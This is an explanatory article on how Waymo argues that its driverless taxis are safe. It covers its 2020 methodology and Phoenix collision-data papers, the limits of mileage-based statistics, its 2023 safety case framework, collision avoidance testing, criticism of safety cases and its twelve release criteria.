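# Waymo's safety case framework and its 2020 safety methodology papers

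## Safety cases and Waymo's 2020 papers

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On October 8, 2020, it opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Until then, only a few hundred "early riders", all bound by non-disclosure agreements, had taken driverless trips there, starting in the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo (2020) said in its launch announcement that 5 to 10 percent of its rides that year had been driverless.

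Three weeks later, on October 30, Waymo published two papers. One describes how the company decides that its cars are ready to drive in a given place without a human driver. The other lists every collision and minor contact its cars had in Phoenix over a stated period. Waymo had to choose its own safety standard as well as meet it. Its accompanying blog post, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, conceded that there was no universally accepted way to evaluate the safety of autonomous vehicles. The Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* reported that federal regulators had left developers to design their own testing and deployment practices and did not require them to report safety data.

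### Safety cases and unreasonable risk

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering society. At that level, an automated driving system (ADS), which includes both hardware and software, performs the whole driving task and must bring the car to a safe stop without human help if something fails. It only has to do this within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed for. In Phoenix in 2020, the ODD covered a mapped suburban area with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, at any hour, but excluded heavy rain and dust storms. Safety therefore has to be assessed for a particular version of the system in a particular ODD, and showing that a system is safe in suburban Phoenix doesn't show that it is safe in downtown San Francisco.

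Older industries answered such questions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator of an offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and British law soon required it. This moved the burden of proof to operators, who could no longer just follow a list of rules but had to identify the hazards of their own platforms and argue that they controlled them. Industries have often adopted safety cases after a disaster, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes; the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is another example.

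Britain's Ministry of Defence included safety cases in its Defence Standard 00-56 for military systems, and UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products, uses almost the same definition. The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021), a set of slides by the Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, gives a small example. The claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them. This argument breaks into smaller claims, each with its own evidence: the system detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them. A critic can then challenge a specific claim or its evidence, such as the detection tests. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*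 explains that UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but no template for writing one.

"Safe" also needs a definition, and the car industry uses the absence of unreasonable risk (AUR). Two international standards cover different sources of risk. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a computer losing power. ISO 21448, still a preliminary specification in 2020, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when perception software fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual posture. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Much of the danger from a car driven by learned software falls under ISO 21448. Both standards define a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Applying AUR therefore means judging which residual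 risk, the risk left after all the safety measures, society would accept. AUR sets no numerical threshold, and it is a different test from "safer than a human driver".

### What test miles could show

The obvious way to avoid such judgements is to drive a lot and count the crashes. For deaths, though, the arithmetic is discouraging.

If fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance that a fleet drives N miles without one is e^(−rN). The 95 percent upper bound on r is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent, since a record with no fatal crashes would be even less likely at any higher rate. Setting e^(−rN) = 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/N.

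VentureBeat reported that by October 2020 Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a human at the wheel. For 74,000 miles the bound is 3/74,000, or roughly 4,050 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's record of no deaths in driverless miles was therefore compatible with a system some 3,700 times as deadly as the average driver. Nobody thought it was that bad, but the reasons for thinking it was safer had to come from something other than the mileage. Adding the rest of the 20 million miles would lower the bound to 15 per 100 million, still about 14 times the human rate, but those miles don't really count because a trained operator was there to prevent crashes.

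The formula can also be solved for the distance needed. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a rate of about 1.09 to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Waymo's driverless fleet has only recently approached the first of these distances, with 271.3 million miles through June 2026 by the company's count.

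*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates, from RAND and two companies, rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection has some merit for calculations involving a handful of deaths, but it doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution.

The 3/N bound also assumes a constant rate, which in practice means one unchanging system, but Waymo kept replacing its software. More driving makes this problem worse. Anyone who adds up miles across releases has to argue that the later releases are no worse than the earlier ones, and that argument needs another kind of evidence. Acceptable rates are easier to demonstrate for less serious events. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles, which Waymo had, could be enough for injuries and crashes if the cars performed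 perfectly.

### From methods to a readiness determination

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith, Ludwick and colleagues (2020) describe what Waymo did instead of relying on mileage. They sort the company's methods into three layers: hardware, ADS behaviour and operations.

The hardware layer consists of the base vehicle, the steering and braking systems, the sensors and the computers. Engineers test these components against specifications and provide backups for those whose failure would be dangerous, including steering, computing and power. This is the most conventional part of the work and the closest to ISO 26262.

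Behaviour is harder to assess, and Waymo judges it by three capabilities: avoiding crashes, completing trips without a human driver, and following the rules of the road. At the design stage, engineers use hazard analysis to work back from a harmful outcome to the failures and misjudgements that could lead to it, then write requirements meant to block each path. Scenario tests check the finished behaviour in simulation and on closed courses, where staff can stage dangerous situations with real vehicles. One collision-avoidance programme has thousands of scenarios in which the car must brake or swerve at once, many of them modelled on mistakes by other road users. These tests include dangerous events that would hardly ever occur in 74,000 miles of suburban driving, but they cover only situations that somebody imagined or had already met.

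Simulated deployments are meant to fill that gap by estimating how the system would perform in aggregate, over many miles of ordinary traffic. Waymo uses two kinds. In log replay, engineers run a new software release on recordings of past drives, so that it meets a great deal of real traffic before it controls a car. Counterfactual simulation starts from moments when a trained operator took over from the software, and estimates what would have happened without the takeover. In both, once the simulated car moves differently from the recorded one, the recorded behaviour of other road users is no longer reliable, and a model of human behaviour has to replace it.

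The operations layer includes remote staff, who can confirm what the ADS detects or give it extra information but don't drive the car. It also includes a risk management programme to identify hazards that changes in the technology might introduce, and a field safety programme to collect concerns from employees, riders and the public once the cars are on the road.

All this feeds into the readiness determination, Waymo's decision that a specific release may operate in specific conditions. Staff set performance criteria for the ODD, review the outputs of all the methods in order, and apply engineering judgement to the facts of that deployment. They use the AUR test, which asks whether the ADS can enter the new conditions without creating unreasonable risk. Waymo's internal Safety Board reviews and approves safety decisions. Victor (2021), a Waymo researcher who co-wrote both 2020 papers, later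 described how the company approves a new software release. A cross-functional group compares the release's performance with targets fixed in advance for each method and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board gives final approval. Fixing the targets in advance makes it harder to justify a release that has fallen short, but outsiders couldn't check those targets, and Waymo first set out its readiness criteria publicly in 2025.

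After approval, the fleet goes driverless in stages. In Phoenix, Waymo moved from cars with operators to driverless rides for early riders, and then to driverless rides for the public. Silicon UK's *Waymo Publishes Safety Data On Self-Driving Cars* reported that the driverless cars kept to about half of a 100-square-mile service area. A small first step exposes people to little risk, whatever the quality of the system. Even a system ten times as deadly as the average driver would have less than a 1 percent chance of killing anyone in 65,000 miles. For the same reason, completing that step without a death is very weak evidence that a large fleet would be safe.

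Webb and colleagues decline to reduce any of this to one score. One available measure was how often operators disengaged the software, which California required companies to report. Waymo's rate there had fallen from 0.09 to 0.076 per 1,000 miles in a year. Waymo thought little of the measure, with some reason, since most takeovers have nothing to do with safety and a company could improve its number by telling operators to intervene less. The other methods also have limits. Crash counts at this mileage provide almost no information about deaths, scenario tests depend on the choice of scenarios, and simulation depends on the models. Waymo's position was that several methods together cover enough of these gaps.

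That may well be right, but it needs an argument that covers how much a good scenario result should weigh against a doubtful simulated one, and what would show that the set of methods has no common blind spot. Webb and colleagues describe the methods and leave such weighing to judgement. In Waymo's (2025) terms, they set out the Safety Framework, which consists of the company's working principles, methods and governance, whereas a safety case documents and tests whether that framework works. Waymo published its approach to building a safety case in 2023.

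### The Phoenix road data

The companion paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), illustrates one of these methods. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators, plus 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It includes every actual contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and the additional contacts that counterfactual simulation predicted.

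Engineers give the software version that was in the car at the time the car's position and motion just before the operator took over, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on for a few seconds. Then they check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, they count no contact. An overlap may be an artefact of the replay. For example, the software might have been slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement when the operator saw that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross and drove on. In the replay, the simulated car slows down and the recorded car behind passes through it, though a real driver would have braked. When there is an overlap, the engineers therefore replace the other road user's recorded behaviour with a model of human collision avoidance that includes a response time and limits on braking and steering. They count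 a contact only if it still occurs with this model, and they estimate its severity from the speeds and angles. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact.

The final count was 47 events, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Schwall and colleagues graded them on the ISO 26262 severity scale, on which S1 begins at a 10 percent chance of at least a minor injury.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated | Total |
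|---|---|---|---|
| S0: no injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| S2 and S3: severe or life-threatening | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only driverless collision was among the more serious. Another car rear-ended a Waymo vehicle that was slowing down, and the striking car's airbag deployed. In the worst event, which was simulated, a driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the Waymo car slowed by 12 miles per hour before an impact whose severity was near the boundary between S1 and S2. In another simulated event, the Waymo car stopped in its lane for a driver coming the wrong way at night, who hit it at 29 miles per hour.

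The actual and simulated events differed in type. Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions in which the other vehicle hit the Waymo car. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 14 were angled collisions, the kind typical of junctions, and nine were sideswipes. An operator can do little about a car approaching from behind but can often brake or steer away from one that pulls out in front. Counting only actual crashes would therefore have missed most of the collisions that a driverless fleet should expect, which is a good argument for the counterfactual method.

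However, the method has its own bias. Schwall and colleagues used a deterministic model, which produces one response to a given situation. Real drivers vary, and a single typical response leaves out the inattentive ones, who make bad crashes more likely. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some collisions avoided in simulation might have occurred if the other driver had been distracted.

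Schwall and colleagues pointed out that Waymo's cars had no road departures, rollovers or collisions with fixed objects, and struck no pedestrians or cyclists. On comparable roads, these types account for about 60 percent of fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock give a national rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, at which an average driver would have about 12 in 6.1 million miles. Road departures, rollovers and fixed-object collisions make up a fifth of reported crashes on such roads, so two or three would be expected, and zero is mildly encouraging. Only 2 percent of reported crashes involve striking a pedestrian or cyclist, so the expected number is about 0.25, and most average drivers would also have struck no one. Schwall and colleagues wrote that the mileage was enough to detect moderate to large differences in S0 and S1 events but not to support any meaningful conclusion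 about S2 and S3.

### Reception in 2020 and 2021

The warmest response came from Brad Templeton, a commentator who had once taken Waymo's safety-driver training. In *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, Templeton (2020) praised a degree of openness that no competitor had matched and said that Waymo should deploy at scale. When a reader asked about his shareholdings, he replied that they were too small to affect his opinion. He estimated that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 contacts of all sizes over the same distance, a range that includes Waymo's 47. His claim of superhuman safety rested instead on fault, since nearly every event, by Waymo's account, involved an error or violation by somebody else.

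Fault is an unreliable measure for this purpose because a car can be legally blameless and still drive in a way that gets it hit. Lee (2020) reported for Reuters that Phoenix residents had complained that the vans stopped too often and invited rear-end collisions. Matthew Schwall, the paper's lead author, told reporters that Waymo's cars had no more rear-end collisions than the average human-driven vehicle in the area, but the paper contains no such comparison. It does acknowledge that in the three events, actual or simulated, where a pedestrian or cyclist touched a stopped car, the car may have stopped in a way the other person didn't expect. Templeton raised the same concern but thought the overall contact rate was evidence against a large effect.

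As the Daily Herald pointed out, Waymo's human operators did better than its software in the 29 simulated cases, and they avoided contact altogether in 27 of them. This is largely because cases were listed only if the software failed where the operator had avoided a collision or at least made it less severe. The operators also only had to watch for trouble, so they are a higher standard than ordinary drivers.

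VentureBeat was more critical, noting that Waymo had left out its other test cities and the earlier years of its taxi service, and that without outside vetting it could underreport or misrepresent its results. Nothing suggests that it did, and a company trying to look good would probably not have included 29 simulated crashes. Still, readers had to trust Waymo, which chose the period, the place and the simulation model. Schwall declined to tell reporters whether the company would publish such data regularly.

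In February 2021, Koopman compared Waymo's 6 million test miles with its 65,000 driverless miles and asked how anyone would argue that larger fleets were safe. He wrote that brute-force testing and fixing gets a system through the first few "nines" of reliability, but not all of them. He expected the answer to involve safety cases and the concepts of UL 4600, with reports from the road used to identify claims in the safety argument that were no longer true.

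## The 2023 framework for arguing that the system is safe

In December 2020, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, used its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* to ask for comments on how to define, assess and manage the safety of automated driving. Waymo responded in April 2021 by proposing regulation in phases, starting with self-certification. Each manufacturer would write a detailed safety case for its own system and vouch for it. Because each company would judge its own argument, a lot would depend on what counted as a good one.

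Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company whose founder Chris Urmson had led engineering on Google's project, published a safety case framework nearly two years before Waymo did, according to The Verge Today. Waymo's followed in March 2023. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explained how the company builds its safety case but didn't publish the case itself. The case covers the whole driverless taxi service, including dispatch, rider support and remote assistance. Waymo's announcement, *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), also required a safety case to justify its own tests by showing that the acceptance criteria are sufficient and the evaluation methods credible, which the 2020 papers hadn't done.

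### From hazards to acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a stated test that a risk must pass to count as acceptable. Before choosing these tests, a developer needs to list what could go wrong. Favarò and colleagues divide hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as driving too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service in a complicated world, where a malicious stranger might get into a car. The kinds overlap, and a hazard of one kind can have a remedy of another. For example, the car can drive more slowly to make up for a blind spot.

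For each hazard, engineers trace a causal chain to harm. Suppose low sun dazzles a camera, so the software would miss a pedestrian at a crossing. The sun is the triggering condition, and driving on without slowing is the hazardous behaviour. Harm then depends on exposure, which is whether anyone is on the crossing, and on controllability, which is whether anyone can avoid the collision in time. The older standards define controllability by how people react, and in 2023 engineers had no consensus on how to account for a driverless car's ability to recover from its own mistake.

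A criterion can apply to any link in this chain. Collision counts are lagging indicators, which measure harm after it has happened. Hazardous behaviours are leading indicators, which are attractive because they occur much more often, but their value depends on how well the assumed connection with harm holds. The chain also works only for known hazards. Finding unknown ones is a separate task, which Waymo calls discovery.

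A developer could have dozens of criteria and still leave a gap. To make gaps visible, Favarò and colleagues place every criterion for behavioural hazards on five dimensions:

- Severity potential is how bad the consequences could be. For injuries, Waymo uses a medical scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).
- Conflict role is whether the Waymo car is the initiator, which first does something surprising that another road user must act on, or the responder. This is a different question from legal fault.
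- Behavioural capability is what the car has to be good at: complying with traffic law, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once in a conflict.
- Functionality status is nominal when everything works and degraded when something has failed. Human benchmarks are scarce for degraded driving, since a burst tyre happens to human drivers too but a software failure has no obvious human equivalent.
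- Level of aggregation is whether the criterion allows a judgement about a single event or only about a rate or total.

Without severity, the axes give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, and several methods can cover the same one. The map shows gaps only along its five axes. None of them distinguishes a cyclist from a lorry, so a developer could cover all 24 combinations and still neglect cyclists. Waymo makes that distinction within individual methods.

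### The lifecycle and the credibility assessment

Waymo's safety determination lifecycle has three stages. During development, engineers write requirements and test against them for a stated vehicle, service, ODD and fleet size. At the readiness review, staff predict how the specific release will perform and consider whether field staff are ready to monitor the cars and respond to problems. After deployment, Waymo compares the cars' performance with the prediction, a stage that Favarò and colleagues call "continuous confidence growth".

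Approval therefore comes before the strongest evidence about serious harm, which is expected to take years to collect. A short companion paper by Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023), *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, describes a "credibility paradox" in comparing Waymo's crashes with human ones. Waymo's sensors detect even trivial contacts, but human drivers fail to report an estimated 59.7 percent of crashes that only damage property and 24.3 percent of those that injure someone. The human data on serious crashes are good, but Waymo has had too few such crashes to compare. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo had 20 contacts, none with a reported injury, and only two were comparable to the crashes in a federal database of collisions in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

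The Case Credibility Assessment (CCA) is Waymo's way of judging whether the safety case is credible at a given time. Assessors review the argument from the top-level goal down, checking whether each criterion and its target are reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to establish AUR. They review the evidence from the methods up, checking confidence (whether the engineering is sound and procedures are followed consistently) and coverage (whether the tests represent the conditions that matter). Implementation credibility applies to both the argument and the evidence, and depends on audits, monitoring and updates that keep the case in line with what the company does.

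The CCA partly provides the argument that was missing in 2020, because Waymo now has to write down why a method deserves trust and what it contributes. It still assigns no weights to conflicting results, and Favarò and colleagues accept that showing that a criterion is met can depend on expert judgement.

### A worked example: collision avoidance tests

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* mentioned only briefly that the collision avoidance tests compared the software with a "simulated reference agent". Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explained the tests in detail in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), using the start of driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as an example.

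Each scenario begins with a surprising move by another road user. Test staff usually act out the scene on a closed track, using mannequins where people would be at risk, and record the sensor data. Engineers can then change the speeds or positions to make the scene more dangerous, and run the new software on it in simulation. They synthesise scenes that are too hazardous or impractical to stage, such as those with trams. To check the simulation, staff repeat about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulation must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track.

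The team began with its scenarios from suburban Phoenix and looked for ways the new cities differed. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The team added scenarios in which people break out of a crowd, scooter riders veer off a crossing and somebody jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 "safety groups", each defined by the type of conflict and the other party. Pedestrians and cyclists appeared in 48 percent of the scenarios.

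The benchmark is a model driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is sober and never looks away, a standard no human driver meets all the time. Its response time is based on data on attentive human drivers and is given by T = a + bR, where R is the time the surprising event takes to unfold. The model therefore responds faster to sudden events than to gradual ones. Waymo adjusts the strictness of the test by changing a. It chose a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the model respond faster. Unlike a real driver, the model can then try braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keep whichever turns out best.

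The Robot Report described a separate trial of NIEON in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. The model driver prevented 62 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, and Waymo's software did better. These results make NIEON a demanding standard, though its exact level depends on values of a that Kusano and colleagues don't give.

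Waymo counts collisions and impacts with a substantial estimated chance of serious injury. The threshold for that chance is 5 percent for collisions between vehicles, 10 percent for most people outside a car and 1.5 percent for child pedestrians. To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in every safety group, and also across all vehicle conflicts and all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It passed, but the paper gives no scores, so readers can't tell by how much. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the criterion more loosely, with minimum passing scores that vary between groups, and leaves out the figures.

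The most informative result concerns the scenario set's coverage. Before the launch, the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which another road user had started the conflict. The set had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25 percent, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Kusano and colleagues emphasise that most events were already covered, and they added scenarios for the rest. Still, 25 percent is a large gap for a set that was meant to be representative, and it would be useful to know how many of the next 419 collisions would also have had no equivalent.

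On the five dimensions, the tests cover the following part of the space.

| Dimension | What the tests cover | What they leave to other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Severity potential | Low to potentially high | Firmer evidence at the high end |
| Conflict role | Responder | Initiator |
| Behavioural capability | Collision avoidance | Conflict avoidance, legal compliance |
| Functionality status | Nominal | Degraded |
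| Level of aggregation | Aggregate | Single events |

The initiator role is the most important omission. If a Waymo car pulls out in front of a cyclist, the Waymo car has made the mistake, and testing how it reacts to other people's mistakes provides no evidence about how often this happens. The tests also don't estimate whether a third vehicle would hit the Waymo car after it brakes hard, though most of the actual contacts in the 2020 data were rear-end collisions. Because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, the results can't be turned into a crash rate.

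Favarò and colleagues use the same template for every method. Filled in for this one, it reads roughly as follows:

- Claim: Matching or beating NIEON in each group is an explicit criterion for predicted driverless performance, covering collision avoidance by a fully working car in the responder role, in the stated deployment.
- Subclaim 1: This criterion is reasonable.
- Subclaim 2: Collision avoidance testing provides credible evidence that the software meets it.

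A table supports each subclaim, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counterarguments. The published test suggests what some entries might contain. For the first subclaim, the argument might be that people can reasonably expect sober, attentive driving, and the evidence might be the reconstructed crashes, which indicate that such driving prevents much harm. For the second, the evidence might include the track checks and about ten repeat runs, in which scores for collisions rarely changed by more than 1.5 percent. Kusano and colleagues rejected one alternative, adaptive testing, in which a program searches for scenarios where the software is likely to fail. They prefer a fixed set because it lets them compare one release with the next, and they use other methods to look for unknown failures.

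### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to make such an argument will tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away evidence that it isn't. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the approach. The bias may also affect regulators. In a 2014 thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of whoever presents it. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft didn't suffer badly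 from the same bias.

After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety", according to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write the case at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research finding that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

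Favarò and colleagues answer Leveson's criticism directly. They added the columns for limitations and counterarguments in response to it, and the counterarguments column requires the case's writers to name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. These writers are certified safety experts who didn't develop or practise the methods they write about. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Publishing the approach before the case should also make it harder to leave out unfavourable results later.

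These are sensible precautions, and better than a bare list of supporting evidence. But everyone involved works for Waymo, and an outside audit came only in 2025. The counterargument column records objections that the authors have already rejected. This is useful to a reader who wants to reopen a decision, but it is a weaker check than assigning someone to show that the system is unsafe. Waymo was also already running driverless cars in Arizona and California under its Safety Framework when its staff set out to write the formal case, so they were documenting a framework whose conclusion the company had acted on.

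One result from the collision avoidance tests shows how hard confirmation bias would be to detect. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Reviewers found that it braked earlier and harder where the old release had passed close by the pedestrian. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing, since the release still met the criterion. The difference, measured against NIEON, was a single collision. The reviewers' explanation is plausible and probably correct, but biased reviewers could have given the same one. To tell the difference, one would have to see whether reviewers examine unexpectedly good scores just as closely.

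### Unreasonable risk and safer-than-human driving

A simpler standard would require the cars to do less harm than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this positive risk balance and notes that people usually measure it by deaths. A German government ethics commission made it a condition for approving automated driving.

AUR can be stricter than positive risk balance. Suppose that human drivers seriously injure 90 car occupants and 10 pedestrians over some distance, and that a driverless fleet covering the same distance on the same roads seriously injures 40 occupants and 20 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 60, which is a positive risk balance, but serious injuries to pedestrians double. A society could reasonably find that unacceptable. Koopman and Widen therefore treat positive risk balance as one condition among several, alongside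 limits on shifting risk to vulnerable people and a ban on negligent driving by the computer. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) builds on that work and discusses whether the definition of safety needs to change.

AUR could also be weaker, since its definition doesn't require a system to be safer than human drivers. Regulators tend to combine the two ideas. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) found that United Nations and European Union rules both define safety as AUR but use human driving as the baseline for their acceptance criteria. The review describes this as a minor weakness, because it leaves unclear how to deal with anything that net accident statistics don't capture.

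Francesca Favarò, the lead author of Waymo's 2023 framework, wrote a 2021 paper on the relationship between the two standards. As Kusano and colleagues summarise it, she recognised that different groups may disagree about how much an aggregate comparison is worth and whether it is enough. Waymo holds that a comparison with human crash rates supports a finding of AUR but can't establish it alone, because a good average may hide unacceptable driving in particular situations.

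The collision avoidance criterion puts this into practice. Its benchmark is a human driver who is better than average, and a good score in conflicts with cars can't offset a bad one in conflicts with pedestrians. The imaginary fleet above could fail this test if its extra injuries came from pedestrians stepping out unexpectedly, but it might pass if its own cars had started those conflicts.

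## Release criteria, outside criticism and the road record

Collision avoidance testing is one of twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo applies before it deploys a new release. Waymo published the full list in 2025 in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, where Favarò and colleagues restate its 2020 methods as conditions for approval. The criteria are also the main branches of the safety case, which supports each one with the two subclaims from the 2023 template.

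### The twelve criteria

Six of the twelve criteria concern how well the car is likely to drive, and the rest concern the safety work behind it. A release meets the second six when staff have completed that work thoroughly. Favarò and colleagues call four of them process criteria. The other two, cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates, fit with those four because they also depend on whether staff have dealt with the problems they found.

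| Type | Criterion | What Waymo judges |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Collisions and injury risk, against a model driver, when others start the conflict |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against an adjusted human rate |
| Driving | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and strandings |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Scenario scores, and how often the car breaks the rules that matter most |
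| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High severity | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could badly injure someone |
| Process | System safety | Whether hazard analyses are complete and the resulting requirements are in place |
| Process | Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and handled known vulnerabilities |
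| Process | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that hasn't |
| Process | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved bugs, rating each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Process | Risk management | Whether every remaining risk above "very low" has a review, an approval and a deadline |
| Process | Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service and leads to action |

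A new release must meet a criterion for predicted collision risk, which uses the 2020 Phoenix paper's method of counting both actual and simulated contacts. Engineers also check whether the release does worse than earlier ones.

The high severity criterion covers some of what the collision avoidance tests omit. It can include conflicts that the Waymo car starts, and it includes the rate at which staff are still discovering new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A falling rate is a reasonable sign that fewer such scenarios remain unknown. The rate would be useful to know, given the gaps Waymo found in its collision avoidance set in 2022.

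Impeded progress is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because a car that stops near fast traffic can cause a crash, and one that blocks a street can delay an ambulance. This criterion also conflicts with others. A car can avoid many collisions and violations by stopping in every uncertain situation, but it then obstructs other road users. The 2025 school bus recall came from software that balanced these criteria badly.

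### How the criteria become a decision

Each method has an owner, a specialist who runs it and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the targets, and the Safety Board approves them. Later in the cycle, the owners report on how the release performed, and the committee reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation for the board to decide on.

Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board can leave a new condition, such as denser fog, out of the approved ODD. It can also roll the release out slowly, cap the fleet's miles, and divide those miles among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

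A mileage cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction, as the small first step in Phoenix did. If reviewers expect 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles and the true rate is ten times as high, a fleet capped at 2 million miles would have one such crash on average, compared with 50 over 100 million miles. The cap gives the company time to notice its mistake, but it doesn't reduce the risk each passing car poses to a pedestrian.

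As in 2020, the company uses judgement to combine the results. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources isn't currently achievable. No criterion formally outranks the others. One failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments. New criteria usually start as background information and may later "graduate" into the formal review.

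The paper contains no numerical targets. Its high severity criterion has the letter X in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues explain that industry and regulators must first agree on measures and then on minimum benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to propose industry-wide numbers, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish its own targets, which the board has to approve before each review.

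### Who checks, and against what standard

Outsiders don't have the targets or the full safety case, so they can see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers but not how good that evidence has to be. They also have to trust the company's account of how it reached a decision. The method owners, the committee, the board and the people who write the safety case all work for Waymo.

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited the safety case programme. Waymo says the auditors reviewed its policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied them. The auditors confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. Waymo reports no verdict from them on whether the cars are safe or the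 thresholds strict enough. The audit is decent evidence that Waymo runs its programme as described, but it provides very little evidence about the risk on the road.

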